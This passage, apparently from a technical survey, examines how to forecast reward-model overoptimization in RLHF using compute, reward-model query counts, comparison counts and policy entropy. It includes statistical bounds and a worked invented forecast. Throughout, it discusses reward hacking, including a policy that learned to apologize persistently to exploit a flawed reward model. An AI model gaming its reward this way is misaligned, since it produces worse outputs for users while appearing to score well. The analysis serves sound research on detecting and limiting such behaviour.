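Experiments with checkable answers cover more sizes, and their results could point the other way. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted the error rate E, the share of problems a model failed, with

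log E = −k(N) × log C + constant, where k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N).

The constant k, which is larger when errors fall faster as compute grows, also rose with model size, but only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because it could take more steps. In the ScaleRL experiments, Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of that model's reinforcement-learning compute.

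If larger policies also learn to exploit a reward model faster, their gold reward could peak at less compute than the KL results suggest. The experiments with checkable answers cannot show whether this happens, because they used no learned reward model.

### What developers disclose

Published compute figures are too sparse to place most frontier models on a compute axis. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Their own longest run also took 100,000 GPU-hours, but on Nvidia GB200 chips instead of the older H800s, so the two runs used different amounts of compute.

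Other developers have published ratios or trends. OpenAI reported more than a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. OpenAI did not release details of how it trained the o1 models, so the compute used for o1 is unknown. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Converting those steps to compute would require the batch size, response length and model size.

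A compute ratio also doesn't measure how far a policy has moved. A developer can use ten times the compute by taking ten times as many steps, which without a KL penalty could move the policy about ten times as far from its starting point. Making responses ten times as long uses about as much compute but adds no updates. To forecast gold reward, an outsider would need to know which of these the developer did and how much of the reward came from learned reward models.

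## Reward-model queries as the axis

A reward-model query is one response scored by the reward model. For best-of-n, the number of queries per prompt is n. For reinforcement learning, the total is

Q = steps × prompts per step × responses per prompt.

A run of 3,000 steps, with 48 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, makes 2.3 million queries. Longer responses and extra update passes over a batch use more compute but leave Q unchanged. Q counts only scores that influence the policy. Scoring held-out responses for a chart adds no optimization unless the developer uses the chart to choose a checkpoint.

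Queries keep accumulating after KL has stopped growing, and each one is another chance to find an error in the reward model. If one in a million of a policy's responses exploits some error, the chance that at least one such response has appeared is about 10% after 100,000 queries, 63% after a million and nearly 100% after ten million. But the same number of queries can change a policy a little or a lot, depending on how the training method uses the scores.

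### Best-of-n: pressure that grows with log n

Multiplying n by ten raises the KL given by the best-of-n formula by log 10 − 0.9/n, which is always less than 2.31 nats. The winning score also grows slowly. The last column assumes proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| Queries per prompt | KL formula (nats) | Average proxy reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 |
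| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 |

The true KL never exceeds the formula's value, but it can lag behind and then rise by more than the formula's 2.3 nats when n grows tenfold. In the earlier example with five responses, one of them very rare, the true KL rises from 1.8 nats at n = 1,000 to 5.7 at n = 10,000.

On a single prompt, most additional queries do not change the winning answer. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge". A sentence about tornadoes won at 100, 300 and 1,000, and one about bore holes won at 3,000 and 10,000. Between n = 100 and n = 30,000, the winning proxy score rose only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold score rose from −0.34 to 0.55. The gold score follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

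### Why reinforcement learning gets more from each query

Best-of-n draws every response from the reference policy, so the thousandth draw is no more likely to be unusual than the first. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's earlier scores change the policy that generates later batches.

Suppose an answer gets a very high proxy reward if it has three independent features, each of which appears in one response in 1,000. All three occur together once in a billion responses, so best-of-n needs around a billion draws to find them. If each feature also raises the score on its own, reinforcement learning can find one within a few thousand queries, make it common, and then find the next among responses that already have the first, so the whole search might take tens of thousands of queries. If only the full combination raises the score, responses with one or two features earn no extra reward,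 and reinforcement learning also needs around a billion queries.

KL grows differently with queries in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. In the unpenalized runs of 2022, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and so with the square of Q when batch size is fixed. Ten times the queries gives about a hundred times the KL, until a penalty or something else stops the growth. A curve that forecasts gold reward from log n for best-of-n therefore can't be reused for reinforcement learning by replacing n with Q.

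### What adaptive queries can add

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which an analyst keeps returning to one dataset and lets earlier results decide what to test next. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, considered an analyst who can report any of m estimates and chooses one after looking at the data. If every estimate has a sub-Gaussian error of scale σ, the average error of the chosen estimate is at most

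σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates. It measures how much the choice depends on the errors. An analyst who chooses before seeing the data has I = 0, so her estimate is unbiased. One who picks the highest of m equally good estimates has I = log m. For m = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ, and with normal errors the actual bias is 3.2σ. If one estimate is truly much better than the rest, she will pick it in almost any dataset, so I is small and so is the bias.

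In the reward-model version, the estimates are proxy rewards, the true values are gold rewards, and the bias is the part of the winning score that comes from error. Best-of-n picks the highest estimate, which is why its optimization pressure grows logarithmically with n.

With adaptive queries, I after k queries is at most the sum of the information each answer revealed beyond the earlier answers. Russo and Zou give an example of how much worse the bias can become. An analyst has n measurements of each of k quantities, all truly zero, and looks for a weighted combination with a high average, where the squared weights must sum to 1. With n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and a standard deviation σ = 1, each measured average is off by about 0.01. Reporting the largest of the thousand gives about 0.03. If she looks up all thousand averages and weights each quantity in proportion to its average, the combination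 scores about 0.32. The bias of this second method is about σ√(k/n), while picking the largest gives at most σ√(2 log(k)/n).

A reward model might overrate a thousand small features of style. Best-of-n can only pick from the responses it sampled, and no single response is likely to have all of these features. Reinforcement learning can change the policy's parameters to make all of the features more common at once.

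In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found the same √(k/n) growth in machine-learning competitions, where n is the number of hidden labels behind the public leaderboard. A contestant submits k random sets of yes-or-no labels, discards those that score below chance, and takes a majority vote among the rest. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the vote scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but stayed at chance on 8,000 other labels. The random submissions don't depend on earlier scores, and the bias comes from combining them afterwards, whereas best-of-n doesn't combine samples.

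These are worst cases, and real analysts can overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored on 3,600 public labels, and found little overfitting. They suggest that people may mostly check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best. Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, enforces this check by releasing a new score only after a significant improvement. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), an attacker who submits random labels to the Ladder soon stops receiving new feedback, because random labels become increasingly unlikely to beat the best score so far.

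Reinforcement learning is more like the attack than like those contestants, since below-average scores also shape the update. Developers could slow overoptimization by adding noise to the scores. Russo and Zou prove that, with normal errors and noise that grows as queries accumulate, the error grows at most with the fourth root of the number of queries instead of the square root. For 10,000 queries, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100. The noise would also slow learning about real quality.

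### Where the comparison with a test set fails

Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A test set's errors come from which examples it happens to contain, and they shrink as 1/√n. A reward model has no equivalent n, and substituting its number of training comparisons gives a badly wrong prediction. With k = 60,000 draws and n = 90,000 comparisons, σ√(2 log k/n) gives a bias below 0.02 standard deviations. In the 2022 experiments, selecting the best of at most 60,000 draws was enough to make gold reward fall.

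The size of the error also changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the reward model learns from responses sampled from the starting policy. If training leads the policy to produce text unlike those responses, σ can grow, so a late query may expose a much larger error than an early one. This differs from a leaderboard, where every submission is scored on the same examples.

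Heavy-tailed errors are a further problem because the σ√(2I) bound does not apply to them. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures for these errors, and concludes that the right one depends on the tails.

The theory limits the gap between proxy and gold reward, but that gap can grow without gold reward falling. In the leaderboard attack, for example, true accuracy stays at 50% throughout. Gold reward falls only if the changes that raise the proxy score also make responses worse. A forecaster therefore can't treat √Q as a law for gold reward, though it suggests that log Q may greatly understate how far adaptive training can widen the gap.

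### Repeated queries

Once a policy has narrowed, many queries repeat earlier ones. If the policy gives the same response to a prompt 90% of the time and a new one otherwise, 16 samples contain 2.6 different responses on average, and at 99% they contain 1.2.

Repeating a query exactly reveals nothing, because a fixed reward model gives the same score again, so the repeat adds zero to Russo and Zou's sum. A near-duplicate adds little. Suppose errors are normally distributed and each observation of an error during training includes noise with the same variance as the error. A query about an unfamiliar response then reveals ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. If the error has a correlation of 0.99 with one that is already known, only 2% of its variance is new, and the query reveals 0.01 nats, about 1/35 as much.

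Even so, repeated queries can lower gold reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed. Apologies after the first few revealed no new error, but each high score made the next apology more likely. The number of distinct responses therefore measures how much of the reward model the policy has explored, while the total number of queries tracks how many opportunities there were to reinforce what it found.

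Researchers can log both Q and the number of distinct responses, counting near-duplicates as one response if their internal representations are close. The apology study compared the representations of eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and found clearly different patterns of similarity in the two groups. If the number of distinct responses stops growing while Q keeps rising, training is unlikely to discover a new exploit, but it may still be making an old one more common.

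### Preference comparisons are a different quantity

Preference comparisons, the judgments used to train the reward model, add new information about quality, whereas a query only returns a score based on what the reward model has already learned, including its mistakes. A developer can make millions of queries without collecting any more comparisons.

Reusing old comparisons does not replace collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and did not improve gold reward. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave much better gold reward. More data improved the results further, but α and β did not follow a simple law in the number of comparisons.

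Aouad and colleagues looked for a law in the highest gold reward that a policy can reach. In their model of normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, each possible response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and the starting policy has no information about gold reward. They prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

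The part with K is the limit σ√(2·KL) again. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of about 2pM responses.

To turn this into a bound, let Z be the amount by which the best suitable, compared response exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. For any positive t,

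average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

The average of Z is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This follows from taking logs, dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the smallest bound, as in the proof of the KL limit.

With p = 0.01 and σ = 1, this limit is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times the data less than doubles it. A further tenfold increase, to three million, raises it to 4.7. The formula can also help set a KL budget, because at 300,000 comparisons a budget above 8.7 nats does not raise the limit further.

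A matching construction shows that the upper bound is close to the best possible. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses (774 for M = 300,000) reveals their full ranking. A policy can then choose the top response from a random subset small enough to fit the KL budget. Its gain is at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when p√(2M) is at least 4. For a fixed p and large budgets, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about √2. If labelers make random errors, the upper bound stays the same and the lower bound has a smaller constant.

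These formulas do not depend on Q. Querying the proxy more often during training adds no information about gold reward beyond what the M comparisons provided. More queries can bring a policy up to the limit or lead to overoptimization, but they cannot raise the limit. In practice, reward models start from pretrained language models that already contain some information about good answers, and they generalize to responses that nobody has compared. The mathematical model represents all of this through p, which no one has measured for real prompts.

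### Testing the comparison law

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

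They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, about a million queries per proxy. From this pool they estimated the gold reward of best-of-n for n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of 8 nats, and recorded the highest value. They also reweighted the same responses by e^(r/λ), the weighting that gives the optimal policy in KL-penalized training.

For each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies, using four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variation that the fit explains, for four of the ten settings. "Noisy" labels are random choices weighted by the difference in gold reward, and about a third of them differ from the exact labels.

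| Proxy, labels, method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n (main setting) | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, two such curves that agree at both endpoints differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. At 30 million comparisons, the predicted rise would be 1.74 times the measured one under log M and 1.59 times under √(log M).

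The number of prompts and the number of reward-model updates also changed with M. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so greater variety could explain part of the improvement. The reward model received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The repeated-data test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone help little, although they used different models.

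The law also describes only the peak. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They capped n at 8,192, so the true peak may sometimes be at a larger n. They trained no policies, so they did not test adaptive queries.

Their theory also does not explain the decline after the peak. In the matching construction, the proxy reward for each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so optimizing this proxy harder can never lower gold reward. Real reward models lack this property. The number of comparisons can help predict how high gold reward will rise, but not when it will start to fall or how far.

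## Policy entropy as the axis

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a policy is about its next token. It often falls during training and can keep falling after KL divergence has leveled off, so it could replace KL as the horizontal axis in those cases. However, entropy cannot fall below zero, and common training settings can hold it constant or make it rise.

### Entropy per token and per response

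At each position t in a response, the policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p. The entropy at that position is

H_t = −(sum of p × log p over the vocabulary).

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.056 nats. Training logs usually show token-level entropy, which is H_t averaged over the positions in each response and then over responses.

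Response-level entropy, H(π), treats the whole response as a single choice. It equals the sum of H_t over a response's positions, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. If every response has 1,000 tokens and token-level entropy is 0.01 nats, response-level entropy is 10 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 22,000 responses. A policy whose logged token-level entropy is near zero can therefore still give many different responses.

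If responses vary in length, multiplying the logged per-token entropy by the average length can give the wrong response-level entropy. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each and half have 900 tokens at 0.1 nats each. Response-level entropy is 70 nats, but multiplying the average of 0.3 nats per token by the average length of 500 tokens gives 150. Length also matters when developers reward entropy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that a policy can trivially increase an entropy term by writing longer responses.

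### How entropy can fall while KL stays flat

The formula used earlier to find the hard ceiling connects entropy to KL:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy − H(π).

The cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the policy's responses under the reference policy. KL stays flat whenever cross-entropy and entropy change by the same amount.

| Policy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
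| Chooses evenly among 1,000 responses, each with a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Always gives one response with a reference probability of 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Always gives one response with a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

Neither KL nor entropy can be used as a proxy for the other. The first two policies have the same KL but very different entropies, and the last two have the same entropy but different KL.

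In a run with 300-token responses and KL held at 20 nats, token-level entropy could fall from 0.3 to 0.1 nats. Response-level entropy would then fall from 90 to 30 nats, and cross-entropy from 110 to 50. The policy would be producing a narrower range of responses that are more likely under the reference policy. A KL penalty allows this because it applies only to the difference between cross-entropy and entropy. Once the policy reaches the optimum of the penalized objective, though, it stops changing, and entropy levels off too.

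Gold reward can also change while KL and entropy both stay flat. If the reference policy is uniform over L responses, cross-entropy is log L, so KL is log L − H(π) and a fixed KL fixes the entropy. The earlier three-response example had a uniform reference policy, and its average gold reward fell from 0.63 to −0.63 at constant KL. Plotting that gold reward against entropy would give a vertical line, just as plotting it against KL does.

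### A law that predicts accuracy from entropy

The best-known entropy law comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. By default they used no KL penalty. They compared token-level entropy H on the training prompts with accuracy R on held-out problems and found

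R = −a·e^H + b.

With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. Under the law, accuracy cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy.

To test the law as a forecast, the researchers fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200. The root-mean-square error averaged 0.9% for mathematics and 1.2% for coding. For the final step alone, the error was 0.5% for mathematics and 1.9% for coding.

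The coefficients a and b barely changed when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different algorithms. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they varied smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the researchers suggest predicting a large model's results from those of smaller models. They caution that the law may not be universal, since other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from another policy.

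The law does not include time, so to predict accuracy at step 10,000, a forecaster must first predict entropy at that step, which is a separate problem. Without an entropy forecast, the forecaster can predict only the limit, b − a, and not when accuracy will reach it.

Small prediction errors between 0 and 0.5 nats are also weak evidence that the curve is exponential, because e^H differs from a straight line over that range by at most about 6% of its total rise.

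Entropy also levels off early, so a forecaster who switched to it because KL had leveled off would soon have the same problem. On average across the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient updates. By update 800, these figures were 94% and over 93%. If entropy is down to 0.02 nats by then and a = 0.2, under the law accuracy can rise by only 0.4 percentage points more, however long training continues.

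### From accuracy to gold reward

Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. Their experiments therefore had no learned proxy and no separate gold reward. If the coefficient a is positive, R in their law always rises as entropy falls, so the law cannot describe a gold reward that peaks and then declines.

Describing overoptimization would take a second term that grows as entropy falls. One possible form is

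gold reward = b − a·e^H − c·e^(−kH),

which peaks at H = log(ck/a)/(k + 1) if ck is greater than a. With a = 1, c = 1 and k = 4, gold reward rises by 0.62 as entropy falls from 0.8 to 0.28 nats, then drops by 0.35 as entropy falls to zero. This formula is only an illustration, with no experiment behind it. Its c and k would presumably depend on the reward model, as β does in the 2022 law.

A search found no study that plots gold reward against policy entropy. The closest match was *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, which studies overoptimization in Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. It plots reward and the entropy bonus during training and gives a win rate for each bonus setting, but none of these results show gold reward as a function of entropy.

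In one experiment, however, accuracy rose and then fell as training reduced entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They rewarded the models for certainty, which they measured in three ways, including low token-level entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level.

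The early gain came mostly from better formatting. The researchers sorted 496 of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to the MATH500 test by correctness and format:

| Training step | Correct answer, right format | Correct answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its breakdown adds up to 261. Either way, the model solved fewer problems at step 40 than before training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence, because words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach, became rarer.

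These results show that lower entropy does not always mean higher accuracy. They are weaker evidence about learned reward models, because the proxy was certainty itself. The outcome also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math, which had much more mathematical training, kept improving.

### Why the same entropy can recur

A good axis should move in one direction during a run, and entropy does not have to. For an idealized training algorithm with learning rate η, Cui and colleagues give the approximation

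change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance(log-probability, advantage),

where the advantage is how much better an action's reward is than average. Entropy falls when the policy's common choices are the better ones, and rises when its rare choices are better.

Suppose a policy gives the correct one of two responses 1% of the time, and training raises this to 50% and then to 99%. Entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.69 nats, then falls back to 0.056. Entropy alone therefore cannot predict accuracy, because the same value corresponds to both 1% and 99%. KL from the initial policy distinguishes the two cases, since it rises from 0 to 4.5 nats.

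In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. Entropy can rise under other settings, including different clipping limits, which restrict how much an update can change a token's probability. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different limits. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio, entropy collapsed. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 let rare tokens with good rewards gain more probability, and entropy rose during training. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 let rare tokens with bad rewards lose more probability, and entropy collapsed most severely. Making more updates on each batch sped up the change in either direction.

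*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping on both sides affects entropy even when the rewards are random. Sampling temperature also affects entropy. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) has a theorem that training REINFORCE on responses sampled at a temperature above 1 raises entropy relative to ordinary sampling, and a temperature below 1 lowers it.

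Developers can also control entropy by adding an entropy bonus to the reward or loss. Cui and colleagues found such bonuses hard to tune. A coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 held entropy steady but did not outperform the other runs, and 0.01 made entropy explode. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that grows while entropy is below a target and shrinks while it is above. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to its starting level and fluctuated around it. Meanwhile, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and surpassed that of the run without a bonus. A plot of accuracy against entropy would show most of that improvement as a nearly vertical line.

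Cui and colleagues' remedies for entropy collapse act on the few tokens that contribute most to it. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. When entropy leveled off in the ordinary run, it was more than ten times as high in the KL-Cov run. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A law fitted to the ordinary run would have predicted lower accuracy at the higher entropy. The limit b − a therefore applies only to a particular way of training, and Cui and colleagues restrict the law to runs without entropy intervention.

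More recent methods adjust entropy during a run. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which trains on only a few examples, keeps entropy above a lower bound. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the clipping limits over time. One schedule raises entropy and then lowers it, and another lowers it, raises it and lowers it again.

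Their third schedule makes entropy oscillate. The clipping limits change to raise entropy when it falls to 20% of its initial value, and to lower it when it passes an upper threshold. That threshold starts at the initial entropy and falls linearly to 20% of it by the end of training. An entropy of 40% of the initial value can therefore recur in every cycle for the first three quarters of the run. The researchers report better results than with standard training, so developers have a reason to use schedules that make entropy useless as an axis.

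### Whether entropy drives performance

A law based on entropy would be more trustworthy if changes in entropy caused changes in performance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by giving each response a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, whether or not it was correct. A random reward is the extreme case of a bad proxy because it contains no information about quality.

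The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under these rewards fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it, the opposite of what the entropy law would predict. The gains without clipping could be unstable. One Llama-based model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

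Lower entropy accompanied better accuracy in some clipped runs. Training on past AIME problems with random rewards improved two stronger models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. The researchers suggest that concentrating probability on a model's most common answers helps when those answers are already correct and can reinforce errors when they are wrong. They conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

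The relationship between entropy and accuracy is also inconsistent with real rewards. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two during training, where −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as entropy fell. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but 0.09 on MATH500, 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. A forecaster would need a different curve for each kind of quality, and some would have opposite slopes.

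The relationship can also change within a run. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) divides training into a rising stage, when performance improves quickly as entropy falls in incorrect responses, and a plateau stage, when learning depends more on particular high-entropy tokens, such as those near the end of a response. Average entropy does not distinguish these tokens from others, so a curve fitted during the first stage may not hold in the second.

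### Entropy as a warning signal

Entropy is still worth logging. If it changes on a fixed set of prompts while KL is flat, the policy must still be changing, so a forecaster should not assume that gold reward has settled. Adding response-level entropy to KL gives the cross-entropy. If entropy and cross-entropy are both falling, the policy is concentrating on responses that were already likely under the reference policy. If both are rising, it is spreading to less likely responses, where the reward model may be less reliable.

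Very low entropy can also be a sign that learning is about to slow. The 2026 paper on clipping schedules cites a result by Shen that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy, so an entropy of 0.01 limits the gradient to 0.02. This fits the earlier explanation that a loss of exploration can flatten KL, and it makes a forecast that extends a steep trend over further steps less trustworthy.

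A collapse in entropy may also make a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave higher probabilities to correct responses than to incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the collapse, worsened this effect, while positive bonuses reduced it. Overconfidence is a good reason to check whether gold reward has fallen, though it does not prove that it has.

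An alarm based on entropy can be false, and it can miss failures. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and calls overall entropy an "ambiguous diagnostic". One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500 at the end. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov, which is meant to preserve entropy, fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. That failure was obvious from response length and answer format, because responses had grown to the length limit and the share with a properly marked final answer had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

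An entropy alarm should therefore prompt a new gold evaluation rather than a prediction that gold reward has fallen. A sensible threshold comes from earlier runs with the same clipping limits, sampling temperature and entropy bonus. The prompts used to measure entropy should also stay the same, because Jin and colleagues found that less varied training data also lowers entropy.

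## Forecasts from one run on each axis

An invented training run shows how far forecasts can diverge when they start from the same measurements. Its gold reward follows the 2022 law for reinforcement learning, with the made-up coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4:

R = d(1 − 0.4 log d).

The distance d grows by 1 every 200 steps. At step 1,200 a KL penalty stops the growth, and KL stays at 36 nats. The developer has measured gold reward up to that step, with a constant batch size and response length.

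| Step | d | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 900 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 36 | 1.70 |

Gold reward peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, just before step 900, then falls by 0.09 before KL levels off. The developer wants a forecast for step 10,000, somewhat beyond the 7,400 steps of the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. The example does not specify gold reward after step 1,200, so its setup does not determine which forecast is correct.

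### The forecast on each axis

On the KL axis, d is still 6 at step 10,000, so the forecast equals the last measurement:

6 × (1 − 0.4 × log 6) = 6 × (1 − 0.717) = 1.70.

This depends on KL staying flat. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes well-tuned runs with a KL penalty in which KL grows at first and then keeps rising slowly. If KL rose from 36 to 64 nats by step 10,000, d would be 8 and the forecast would drop to 1.35.

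On the step axis, the forecaster could keep the 2022 law and assume that d continues to grow by 1 every 200 steps. At step 10,000, d would be 50:

50 × (1 − 0.4 × log 50) = 50 × (1 − 1.565) = −28.2.

By step 1,400, this forecast requires a KL of 49 nats but the logged KL is still 36, so anyone with the KL log can see the problem. An outsider who knows only the step count could easily miss it.

The forecaster could instead drop d and draw a straight line against the logarithm of the step count, through the measurements at steps 900 and 1,200:

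slope = (1.700 − 1.793) / log(1,200/900) = −0.0929 / 0.2877 = −0.323

forecast = 1.700 − 0.323 × log(10,000/1,200) = 1.02.

Reward-model queries and compute give the same 1.02. With a constant batch size and response length, each is a fixed multiple of the step count, and the multiple cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm.

For entropy, suppose that it fell from 0.5 to 0.4 nats per token between steps 900 and 1,200. Refitting the exponential law R = −a·e^H + b to those two points gives

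a = −0.0929 / (e^0.5 − e^0.4) = −0.592

b = 1.700 − 0.592 × e^0.4 = 0.817.

Entropy cannot fall below zero, where the law gives a gold reward of −a + b = 1.41, so the forecast will not drop below that value if entropy keeps falling. At an entropy of 0.2 nats, the forecast is 1.54.

The negative a reverses the relationship that Cui and colleagues found, in which accuracy rose as entropy fell. Fitting the law to data from before the peak would have given a positive a, as they found. If entropy was 0.8 nats at step 400, when gold reward was 1.45, a fit to steps 400 and 900 gives a = 0.60 and a gold reward of 2.18 at zero entropy. That fit would have forecast continued improvement after gold reward had already begun to fall.

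### Applying the floor

With σ = 1 and KL at 36 nats, gold reward cannot fall below −√(2 × 36), or about −8.5. Aouad and colleagues prove the corresponding upper limit on gains. The forecast with growing d falls below −8.5 near step 5,400 and is impossible after that.

That conclusion doesn't depend much on σ, which is 1 for normally distributed gold rewards on the unit-variance scale that Gao and colleagues use. With σ = 2, the floor is −17.0 and the forecast crosses it near step 7,500. A gold reward of −28.2 at step 10,000 is possible only if σ is above 3.3.

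The floor is little help in choosing among the other forecasts. A straight line through the same two points, plotted against step count, gives −1.02 at step 10,000 and reaches −8.5 at about step 34,000. The line in log steps would take more than 10¹⁶ steps to reach that value.

### When the choice of variable matters

These results separate two decisions that are easy to confuse, which variable to use and which function to fit. With steps as the variable, the forecast for step 10,000 depends heavily on the function:

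| Function of steps | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2022 law, with d leveling off at 6 | 1.70 |
| Straight line in log steps | 1.02 |
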